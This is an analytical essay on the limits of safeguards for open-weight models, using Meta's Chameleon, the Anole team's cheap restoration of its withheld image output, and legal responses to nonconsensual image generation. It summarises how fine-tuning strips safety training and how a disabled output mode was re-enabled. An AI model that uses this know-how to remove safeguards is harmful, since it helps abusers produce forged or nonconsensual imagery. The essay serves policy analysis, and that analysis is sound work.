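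Researchers have tried to make the safeguards harder to remove. One approach, introduced in 2024, is tamper-resistant training, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the attack is less effective. It has not worked well so far. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, chose not to use the 2024 method because it was expensive and delicate. They cite two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They also report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing techniques of this kind.

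One team tried removing dangerous material before training began, so that fine-tuning would have no hidden ability to bring back, as with an output mode the model never learned. The team trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological weapons. An automated filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version of the process discarded all of them, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

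The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tests, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user or a search tool put it in the prompt. None of the defences in the study resisted a combination of fine-tuning and supplied documents.

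A milder filter may achieve little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that halving, and found that gpt-oss knew about as much biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data on a topic still leaves a model with a lot to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove their topic altogether.

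Filtering may not work as well for pictures. Removing sexual images from the training data would leave a model little to copy, but a filter that searches captions for certain words will miss images with vague captions, as Aerni and colleagues point out. Forgery is even harder to prevent by filtering, because a model could fake a photograph of a politician taking a bribe after training only on ordinary pictures of the politician and of people handing over envelopes. A developer can't remove every picture of a face or an envelope without making the model much less useful.

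### Harmless fine-tuning of image models

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody is attacking them. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that outputs only images. They took 11 versions, each trained with a different safety method to avoid harmful pictures, and fine-tuned them on harmless images. Then they requested harmful pictures again.

They score each method's robustness as

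$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta h}}$$

where *Δh* is the change in a harm score that runs from 0 to 100. If fine-tuning makes no difference, *R* is 0.5. A lower number means the model became more harmful, and a higher one means it became less so. The table shows five of the methods. The first two columns use everyday photographs, with training that changes either all the weights or only a small set of added ones. In the third, the prompts are in languages other than English and training changes all the weights.

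| Safety method | Photographs, all weights | Photographs, few added weights | Other languages, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.740 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.950 | 0.291 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.923 | 0.340 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.138 |

Safety training for pictures can last through ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the method and the new data. RECE held up in all three cases, and AdvUnlearn in none. ESD did well with photographs and badly with other languages. Testing only one kind of fine-tuning could easily mislead a developer.

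Alam and colleagues call the failures a collapse of safety, which may be too strong. Taken literally, their formula gives AdvUnlearn's 0.159 for a rise of only 1.7 points in the harm score. Unless they rescaled the change first, many of the differences are smaller than they look. Their sample pictures do show several models producing explicit or violent images they had previously avoided, so the problem is real, but its size is unclear.

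### What adding image output does to written refusals

Adding image output to a safety-tuned language model may weaken its refusals in text. In a text-only test, Peng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with three multimodal models that other teams had made from it, giving each the same 630 harmful requests.

| Model | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | 66.0% |
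| Bagel | 51.4% |

Some of the loss of safety appears in the first word of the answer. Qwen2.5-7B assigned 94% of the probability for that word to typical refusal openings, compared with 17% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for Bagel. Tar also occasionally produced image tokens in the middle of text-only tasks.

The comparison doesn't prove that image output caused the loss of safety. Teaching a language model to generate images takes a lot of training, and that much training of any kind could weaken refusals if it includes no safety examples. Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that accepts images but doesn't generate them, gave safe answers to 98.7% of the same requests. Peng and colleagues list it, but not the three image-generating models, as safety tuned. Repeating the safety tuning after adding image output might well have prevented most of the loss.

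Anole probably avoided this problem, since its training did not change Chameleon's text scores. The ordinary text mixed into Lumina-mGPT's training would protect refusals only if it included examples of them.

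## Restrictions added after release

OpenAI can change what ChatGPT will draw by changing the software on its own servers. If it learns that people are making fake passports, it can block those requests for every user the same day. Meta can't do this with Chameleon. Anyone who downloaded the model in June 2024 has their own copy, which still works as it did then. The model doesn't contact Meta when it runs, so Meta can't switch it off and doesn't know who is using it.

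A developer who regrets releasing a model can still rewrite the licence, close the download page, publish a safer version or ask other websites to remove copies. Governments can pass laws about the model or about the pictures people make with it. Most of these measures work best on people who don't have the model yet, and worst on people who have a copy and ignore instructions.

### Ending or rewriting the licence

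Under section 8 of the Chameleon licence, Meta may end the agreement with anyone who breaks one of its terms. That person must then stop using the model and delete it. The bans in section 3, including the one on enabling disabled functions, continue after the licence ends. A former user who keeps a copy and restores image output therefore breaches both the duty to delete the model and the ban on enabling disabled functions.

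Section 8 lets Meta end the licence only if the user breaches its terms. Under Section 7, the licence also ends if the user sues Meta, claiming that Chameleon or its output infringes their rights. It ends on the day they file the claim, so an illustrator who accepted the licence to check whether the model had copied her drawings would lose her permission to use it by suing.

Meta also has to terminate the licence user by user. If it had ended the Anole team's licence, the team would have had to delete Chameleon and probably Anole too. The team owns its changes, but the duty to delete covers any portion of Chameleon, and more than 99% of Anole's weights are Meta's. People who had already downloaded Anole would have been unaffected, because each would have had a separate agreement with Meta on the same terms. To end those agreements, Meta would have had to find each person and show that they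 had done something wrong.

Section 7 may deter a university more than termination does. It requires users to cover Meta's losses from third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. If someone recognised herself in a humiliating picture generated by Anole and sued Meta, Meta could try to recover its losses from the Anole team.

Section 10 goes further by letting Meta change the licence by posting a new version on its website, provided the new terms are "similar in spirit" to the old ones. Changes take effect immediately, and anyone who continues to use the model accepts them. On paper, this gives Meta nearly as much control over Chameleon as OpenAI has over ChatGPT. Meta could add a sentence naming image generation as a disabled function, which would settle the argument about Anole for everyone who used Chameleon after that date. It probably couldn't ban all further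 use, since a ban would hardly be similar in spirit to a licence meant to permit research.

A court might not enforce such a change. US courts have declined to hold customers to new terms that a company posted on its website without telling them, and a researcher who has already downloaded Chameleon has no reason to keep checking Meta's page. Meta could strengthen its case by emailing people about the change, but it has addresses only for those who applied to it directly.

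The new terms have little effect on people who ignore them. Someone using a false name to make fake nude pictures already breaks Meta's use policy and is unlikely to worry about breaking the new terms too. The terms mainly affect people with something to lose, such as a laboratory that wants to publish its results or a company whose lawyers review licences. They also give Meta firmer grounds for asking a website to take down a copy of the model.

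### Closing the download page

Meta could also make its access form stricter, for example by asking for proof of a research position or approving each person by hand. This would affect new downloads from Meta's page but not copies on other pages, whose uploaders decide whether to require a form.

Removing the files altogether has the same weakness, as Microsoft found with a speech model. On 25 August 2025, it released VibeVoice-TTS, which can read a script aloud for up to 90 minutes in up to four voices. Eleven days later, it removed the code because it found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to its *VibeVoice* (2025) page. Microsoft didn't describe those uses, but the page warns about impersonation, fraud and disinformation.

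In its original notice, Microsoft (2025) said the project would stay disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that with a model people run on their own machines, and Microsoft later dropped the phrase.

A user had posted a backup of the project before the notice appeared, and a converted copy of the larger model, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, was still online nearly a year later, in late August 2026. Microsoft's own page still linked to the weights of a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter version, although it marked the online demonstration as disabled. The company had removed the code that ran the model and left some of the weights, the opposite of what one would do to restrict access to it.

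Runway, an AI company in New York, took much longer to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. IEEE Spectrum describes the model as particularly implicated in the production of child sexual abuse images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION image database used to train the model contained links to such material. LAION took the database offline at once and released a version with more than 2,000 links removed eight months later.

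Cleaning the database did not change models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Stanford researcher David Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still public, and Runway removed it from Hugging Face days later, on 29 August 2024. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

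A community copy was on the same site by 7 September. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community* page still listed it with a count of 2.36 million, evidently of downloads. Some of those would be automated, but the number is large for a model its developer had withdrawn 14 months earlier. In July 2026, there was also an archive copy by ZXC172, whose page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, states that Runway had taken down the original.

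The removal caused a small delay for people trying to follow the rules, but would not have affected anyone who already had the file. In July 2025, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, complained that the page had disappeared, making it impossible to accept the licence. Another user replied with the address of the copy.

Both models were well known, which makes withdrawal look less effective than it may be in general. If a developer quietly removed a model that only forty people had downloaded, it might disappear, and nobody would write about it. Popular models are the ones people copy, and also the ones developers are most likely to regret releasing.

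### Publishing a safer version

After withdrawing the VibeVoice-TTS code, Microsoft released a smaller speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, in December 2025. It later added its own voices for users to try, in nine languages and 11 English styles. Microsoft may have intended this partly as a safer alternative, though it doesn't present it that way.

People switch to a replacement model when they want what it offers. ZXC172 describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations out of date, yet its download count shows that newer models have not displaced it. Many users keep an old model for innocent reasons, such as a slow computer or add-ons that work with no other model, but others keep it because it lacks the later restrictions. ABC News describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as "lightly filtered" and reports that Stanford had called it the most popular model for generating explicit images. A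 safer version of Chameleon would similarly have little appeal to someone who wanted the pictures it refused to make.

### What a model host can remove

A host such as Hugging Face can remove copies that the developer doesn't control if they break its rules or someone claims to own them. Before Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stability AI, which had funded the model, asked Hugging Face to remove it, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request, according to its *Legal issue(s)* thread. Stability AI then changed its mind, and the model stayed up.

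Hugging Face also runs some models on its own computers, in small web applications called Spaces. It controls these as fully as OpenAI controls ChatGPT, and could add a filter to all of them or shut one down for everybody. In June 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested how well Hugging Face was using that control. It gave the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for the same picture "but topless". Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that seven of nine complied and that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests.

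AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) also found that 73% of the user requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Hugging Face's policy prohibits intimate images made without consent, but only 3% of the Spaces showed any sign of checking their output. The test of the models used a single plain prompt, so it doesn't show how they would have handled subtler requests, but this hardly matters because the plain prompt usually worked.

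In a letter published on 30 July 2026, two days after WIRED covered the findings, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face what review a tool had to pass before it became public. Such a letter can embarrass a company but doesn't require it to remove anything.

Removing a Space leaves the model's weights available for people to run themselves. If the weights are removed too, users often upload them to another site. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that users had moved over 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. After Transformer asked about specific models that month for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed some and left others.

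Hosting sites' rules still do more than a licence to stop casual misuse. A teenager who would use a free website to make a fake nude image of a classmate may not bother if he has to find the weights, install several programs and buy a graphics card. A determined person will take those steps, and needs only one site that still has the file.

### Marking and detecting pictures

A watermark is a signal in a picture or recording that people don't notice but software can read. VibeVoice's speech was supposed to carry one. If the inference code adds the watermark to a finished picture, anyone running the model themselves can delete that step. A developer can instead train the decoder to produce watermarked pictures, which is harder to undo. This has to be done before release, so Meta can't now add watermarking to the copies of Chameleon's decoder on other people's machines.

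A detector avoids part of this problem because it examines the picture and doesn't depend on the person who made it. A social network can start using one years after a model's release. Chameleon's design suggests a possible method. Its decoder produces every picture the model generates, so passing one of these pictures through the encoder and decoder again should change it less than it would change an ordinary photograph. The same check might catch pictures from Anole and Lumina-mGPT, which use the same image tokeniser. It would need testing on pictures that have been cropped, compressed or lightly edited.

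Even a perfect detector can check only the pictures that pass through a service that uses it. A newspaper could use one to reject a forged photograph, but a detector wouldn't help a woman whose former partner sends a fake picture directly to her parents.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Systems already on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The marking must be robust only as far as is technically feasible, which leaves room for argument about what the rule requires when anyone can edit a model's weights.

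California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. A provider that licenses such a system to others must require them to preserve the system's ability to mark its output. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability.

### How the EU classifies a model by what it produces

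The AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The Commission treats language as the most important output because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It includes images and video because they can also serve many purposes.

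These tests are only indicative. The Commission would exclude a model that transcribes speech but does nothing else well, even though it produces text and even if training it took ten times the required computing. A model's input modes don't affect whether it is included.

Chameleon almost certainly passes both tests. A common estimate of training operations multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the 7B model and the 4.4 trillion tokens reported for its dataset, this gives

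$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.85 \times 10^{23}$$

The published version still generates text, so it stays in the category even without image output. Withholding a mode would matter only if none of the remaining modes were on the Commission's list. For example, a developer that published an image generator restricted to depth maps could argue that the model no longer qualified. The guidelines don't specify whether "can generate" includes an ability hidden in the weights.

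Meta might still argue that Chameleon falls outside the Act. The rules apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even for free, and the Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university would have a better chance with these arguments than Meta, which runs a large AI business. The Commission counts a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market, and it treats the developer who uploads the model, not the hosting site, as the provider.

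If the rules do apply, Meta must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the information for other companies includes the model's input and output modes. Because Meta released Chameleon before August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. None of these duties requires Meta to prevent people from restoring image output. Stricter duties to assess and reduce risks begin at 10²⁵ operations, about ten times the estimate for the larger Chameleon.

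Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to request that providers reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market, and to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could stop Meta from supplying Chameleon, but it couldn't bring back the copies people already have.

### Why a research-only licence does not count as open source

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to produce the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. Chameleon doesn't qualify for this exemption. The European Commission says that limiting a model to non-commercial or research-only use disqualifies its licence, because anyone must be free to use the model.

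Meta's access form could be a second obstacle. The Commission allows developers to verify users for safety reasons, but it treats collecting personal data as payment unless the data is used only to keep the model secure and brings no commercial gain. Meta asks for a date of birth and an affiliation, and would have to explain why it needs them.

It is slightly perverse that a developer who allows any use of a model has less paperwork than one who restricts it to research as a precaution. The exemption makes more sense as a reward for openness than as a safety measure. The Commission does allow open-source licences to include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but a ban on restoring an output mode would probably not be allowed, because the Commission also expects people to be able to modify the model freely.

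### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

In principle, a team that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties when the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. The European Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the team doesn't know how much computing the original used and can't estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations.

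If a team in the EU made a modification the size of Anole today, it would use about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, assuming four hours on an A100 chip running constantly at its top rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second. The table compares this with the threshold for the 7B Chameleon and with a modification the size of Lumina-mGPT.

| Training | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
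| Original 7B Chameleon (estimate) | 1.85 × 10²³ | |
| Threshold, one third of the original | 6.2 × 10²² | 100% |
| Modification the size of Lumina-mGPT | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 10% |
| Modification the size of Anole | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.007% |

The team would have to repeat its training nearly 14,000 times to reach the threshold, so the estimate for the original could be far off without changing the conclusion. The threshold would be higher if Meta went through its dataset more than once. Even the fallback threshold is more than 7,000 times what the team used.

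The Commission justifies the test by saying that a modification of that size can be expected to change a model significantly. This is reasonable for most fine-tuning, but it doesn't mean that smaller modifications leave a model much the same. The hypothetical team would have turned a model that generates only text into one that also generates images, and the Commission's definition treats generating images from a text prompt as an important ability. The test works badly here because Meta had already done the compute-intensive training.

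A regulator could still call the change significant under the general principle, since the one-third test is indicative and the guidelines are not legally binding. I doubt it would, because the Commission tells developers in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will not make them providers, and an exception for a half-hour training run would be awkward. If the regulator did not, nobody would have a duty under these rules to document the restored image output. Even if the team became a provider, it would only have to document its own changes and the data it used for them.

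### The EU ban on sexual images made without consent

A separate ban depends on what a system can produce, however little computing someone used to modify it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, added this ban to the AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. It covers systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

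A provider clearly breaks the ban by supplying a system intended for this purpose. In the text that Jarovsky quotes, the ban also applies when such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and let the provider correct reported misuse. A provider of downloadable weights will struggle to make such corrections, for the reasons already given.

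For a developer who withholds image output, much depends on what counts as a significant modification. A regulator could reasonably treat removing a mask from the image tokens as insignificant. Fine-tuning on Anole's scale is harder to classify, because it takes little computing but some expertise. A developer who never trained the published model to generate images would be in the strongest position. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, and the final version may settle some of these questions.

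Chameleon is probably outside the ban. The published version doesn't produce images, and nobody appears to have shown that a restored version can make a convincing nude of a particular person. Another reason is that the ban covers AI "systems", and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. A website where visitors upload a photograph certainly counts as a system, and weights that come with code to run them might. If Anole could produce such pictures, its team would have more reason for concern than Meta, because it released image output without safety tuning it.

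Penalties for violating the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission sent requests for information about "nudification" apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

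Enforcement started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a report by Politico, reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too soon to judge a law, but the websites were well known and their operators had four months' notice.

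The ban on use is narrower than the ban on supply. It applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make such material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph therefore seems to fall outside the ban, and prosecutors would have to rely on national criminal law.

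### US and UK rules

US federal law focuses on the images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Act doesn't require Hugging Face to remove a model that can make these images, and it doesn't cover someone who makes an image but shows it to nobody.

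In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of websites that created nude images of women and girls, ABC News reported. Such a lawsuit can close a website, but it doesn't affect the same model running on a private computer.

UK law covers more private use. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) notes that the UK, like the EU, has taken steps to ban nudification apps.

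The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, also targets the model itself. It proposed up to five years in prison for possessing, making, adapting or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, the UK charity that finds and removes such images, discusses the use of fine-tuning and small add-on models to produce them, and the word "adapting" appears to cover both. Owning a restored Chameleon would be illegal under this offence only if someone had adapted it for that purpose, and enforcement would depend on the police finding the file.

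## The case for and against releasing models this way

Since a developer can do so little about a model once people have downloaded it, the important decision is what to publish. Releasing a model without one of its output modes is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The case for it needs four premises:

1. The withheld mode carries much of the model's misuse risk.
2. Withholding the mode makes misuse harder by enough to matter.
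3. Researchers keep most of the benefit.
4. People who want the mode can't easily get it elsewhere.

Meta has not made this argument itself, but it must have had a similar reason for releasing Chameleon this way, unless it was mainly protecting its reputation.

A rough inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let *M* be the extra harm people would do if the developer published the mode, *q* the share of that harm that withholding prevents, and *L* the value of the research that withholding rules out. Withholding is worthwhile if

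$$qM > L$$

Nobody can measure these quantities, but the inequality is still useful. If *M* is 100 units of harm and withholding the mode prevents 5% of it, withholding was right only if the lost research was worth less than 5 units. A mode can be very dangerous and still not be worth withholding if outsiders will restore it within two weeks.

### How much of the risk comes from pictures

Some kinds of abuse require images. A written description of a naked classmate is unpleasant, but it can't be passed off as a photograph. 404 Media's count of models made to depict real people, AI Forensics' study of requests on Hugging Face and the Internet Watch Foundation's report on images of child abuse are evidence that people use open image models for this kind of abuse.

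All of this evidence is observational, and it has gaps. A count of models doesn't measure how many pictures people made with them or how many victims there were. One person can upload hundreds of models, and some may sit unused. The people AI Forensics watched had gone looking for a free image editor, and may not resemble those who download a research model. The evidence also doesn't show what would have happened without open models. Some of these users would have turned to a hosted service or to ordinary photo-editing software. The evidence does establish that when people can make pictures without supervision, many of them make sexual pictures of real people.

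It is more doubtful that they would have used Chameleon. The evidence comes mostly from models built to make or edit images, and Chameleon is worse at both. It produces small, square images, and its tokeniser reproduces faces poorly. If a man gave it a photograph of a colleague and asked for an altered version, the woman in the new image would probably look only roughly like her. Nobody appears to have tested this, and fine-tuning might improve the likeness.

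Chameleon's image output was also probably less protected than its text output. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the public Chameleon's text answers were nearly all safe, but the open models that could generate images never refused to make a harmful one. If Meta had released Chameleon's image output with the same tuning, it might well have behaved like those models.

This premise may not hold for more capable models, because their text can do more harm than their pictures. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a model much stronger than Chameleon launched in April 2026, assessed that model's chemical and biological capabilities as likely "high risk" before safeguards. That danger comes mostly from written advice and instructions. Chameleon got about half the questions right on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so it would have given poor advice on weapons. Most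 of the harm it could plausibly have added was in its pictures.

The premise is reasonable for Chameleon, but it weakens as models get better at language. A developer who withheld only image output from a model like Muse Spark would leave the most serious danger in place.

### Casual users and skilled ones

A skilled team needed half an hour of training to restore Chameleon's image output, so withholding it did not stop skilled people. Most people who misuse image models lack that skill, which is the usual defence of withholding, but they can use a model that someone else has restored. Once the Anole team had put its weights online, anyone could download a version of Chameleon that generates images.

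What matters is therefore how long it takes for anyone at all to restore the mode and publish the result. Suppose *n* teams have the skill, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given month. If they act independently, the probability that the mode is still missing at the end of the month is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 100 capable teams each have a 2% chance per month of removing the protection, the chance that it survives is about 13% after one month and below 2% after two. With only five teams, it is about 90% after one month. These numbers are invented, and real teams watch each other, so they don't act independently. But they illustrate why a famous laboratory's model is likely to lose this kind of protection quickly, while an obscure one might keep it for years because nobody tries to remove it.

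Chameleon's protection lasted a few weeks, which was probably too short for society to do anything useful. Nobody could have built a good detector, persuaded social networks to adopt it and passed a law in that time. A two-year delay would have been more useful, because by the summer of 2026 the US takedown rules for fake intimate images were in force and the EU's ban was a few months away.

Inconvenience is a second obstacle for casual users. Running Anole takes a suitable graphics card, some code and the patience to get them working together. leloy's converted copy of Anole had about 2,000 downloads in a month, compared with about 250,000 for Meta's 7B Chameleon. The comparison is rough, because the counts come from different months and leave out the Anole team's own copy. People may also have ignored Anole because better image generators were free. Still, one would expect such a gap if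 inconvenience put most people off.

Inconvenience lasts only until somebody builds a web page, as somebody did for copying voices with MegaTTS 3.

The premise therefore fails for Chameleon. It would hold up better for a published model that had never been trained to generate images, if a developer were willing to pay for the separate training.

### What researchers keep and lose

The public version of Chameleon was still useful to researchers, who could study how one network handles text and images together, test whether it refuses requests when the harmful content is in a photograph, and fine-tune it for their own purposes. The lack of image generation mattered little to people interested only in how a model understands images.

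Chameleon was special because it could produce "any combination of text and images", as Meta put it in the release post, but Meta withheld the image output. Peng and colleagues could run only five of their seven kinds of safety test on the released version. Outsiders also couldn't check the scores for the original model's images, because they didn't have that model.

On the day it released Chameleon without image generation, Meta also released code-completion models, it said, so that outsiders could investigate their behaviour independently. Outsiders couldn't do that with Chameleon's images. Meta also described its own research on whether image generators portray all parts of the world equally well, for which it had collected more than 65,000 human annotations. A sociologist could not have used the published version of Chameleon to test whether it drew a house in Lagos as convincingly as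 one in Lyon.

Some research was possible only because the attempt to withhold image generation failed. In 2025, researchers built on Anole to study whether a model reasons better when it can draw as it works, as a person might sketch a maze to find the way out. The experiment required a model that could produce images as well as text.

Meta hoped that releasing Chameleon would lead to new ways of detecting and mitigating harm. Work of this kind did appear, but much of it used other models. Aerni and colleagues used Janus-Pro, and Alam and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, because both teams needed a model that could generate the images they were studying. The published version of Chameleon would suit building a filter for harmful inputs, and someone may well have used it for that, but it was a poor choice for studying harmful outputs.

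If researchers can easily restore the withheld mode, they lose little, but everyone else can restore it too. A barrier strong enough to prevent this would also keep out the researchers Meta wanted to help. The licence makes the balance slightly worse, because a university lawyer may stop a project that involves enabling a disabled function, while nobody reviews what a man does when he uses the model to make pictures of his colleague.

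Researchers can ask for the full model privately, and some developers do share models that way. This would let outside researchers study the withheld output modes, but most of the research benefit would then come from private access rather than the public release.

### What people could already do without the release

Policy researchers call the risk that a release adds to what people could already do its marginal risk. For a particular kind of misuse, it is the difference between the expected harm with the release and without it:

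$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose that 1,000 people a year would make fake intimate images with existing tools. A new model comes out, 300 of them switch to it, and ten people who would never have done it before start using it too. The new model now has 310 abusers, but it has added only ten. Someone who counted all 310 as the result of the release would overstate the number of additional abusers 31 times. (The marginal risk could still be larger than ten people's worth, if the new model made the switchers' pictures more convincing.)

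The case for withholding image generation depends on which existing tools count as substitutes. In June 2024, few open models worked like Chameleon and could make images, so researchers interested in that design had hardly any alternative. But someone who wants a forged photograph doesn't care whether the software predicts tokens or removes noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public since 2022 and had a huge number of add-ons. SDXL was also free, and it followed prompts better than the version of Chameleon that Meta withheld.

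Chameleon's image output might have added a little risk in narrower cases. For example, a model that writes and illustrates at the same time could produce fake news reports with matching photographs. But a programmer could get much the same result by connecting a language model to an image generator.

By 2026, an image generator that partly shared Chameleon's design was also openly available. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens" to teach AI the difference*, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-Image, a model with 16 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. A nine-billion-parameter module based on a language model composes the picture by predicting image tokens one after another, as Chameleon does. It first produces a rough preview of about 256 tokens to fix the layout, then between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens for the picture itself. A seven-billion-parameter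 diffusion decoder turns these into an image of between 1,024 and 2,048 pixels.

GLM-Image is better suited to forgery than Chameleon in at least one respect. Chameleon's tokens mainly record what a patch of an image looks like, while GLM-Image's also record what the patch shows, such as part of a face or a piece of lettering. Zhipu says this makes the results more reliable. The model is especially good at putting text into pictures, which would help someone fake a document.

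Zhipu says its model needs a graphics processor with more than 80 gigabytes of memory, or several smaller ones, so most home users will have to rent hardware. Anole's weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The Decoder also mentions LongCat-Image, from the Chinese company Meituan, which has only six billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion. Users who find one of these models too demanding can try another.

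The fourth premise was doubtful in 2024 and is plainly false in 2026, at least for ordinary images. The case for withholding an output mode is stronger when the mode is still rare. For example, if only one open model could imitate a voice from two seconds of audio and its developers withheld that ability, people would have no obvious substitute.

A common objection to reasoning about marginal risk is that every developer can point to the models already available and conclude that one more makes no difference. If 20 developers in turn each add 1% to the amount of misuse, the total rises by 22%, although no single release looked important at the time. The process also becomes harder to reverse, since a website that removed one model would have 19 more to deal with.

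The objection is right about developers as a group, but it doesn't give a single developer much reason to hold back. Meta could have withheld Chameleon's image output indefinitely without affecting Stable Diffusion. Any remedy therefore has to cover developers collectively. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for standards that set clear thresholds for open release, alongside stronger safeguards and a more resilient society. A threshold that applied to every developer would at least prevent them from justifying their own releases by pointing to others'. It would have to apply in China as well as the United States, which would be difficult to achieve.

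When an output mode is available elsewhere, releasing it does less good as well as less harm, which defenders of open release sometimes forget. If a forger can use GLM-Image instead of Chameleon, so can many researchers. Both *M* and *L* shrink, so withholding a common output mode makes little difference.

### What Meta publishes now

Meta no longer seems to release its main models the way it released Chameleon. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights and offered a "private preview" only to selected partners. *Life After Llama* describes concern among developers who had built projects on Meta's earlier open-weight models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and it has since published two sets of weights.

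On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run locally. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), lists the licence as Apache 2.0, so companies can use the model as freely as researchers can. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it accepts text, images and video, and consists of a two-billion-parameter image encoder and a 28-billion-parameter text decoder.

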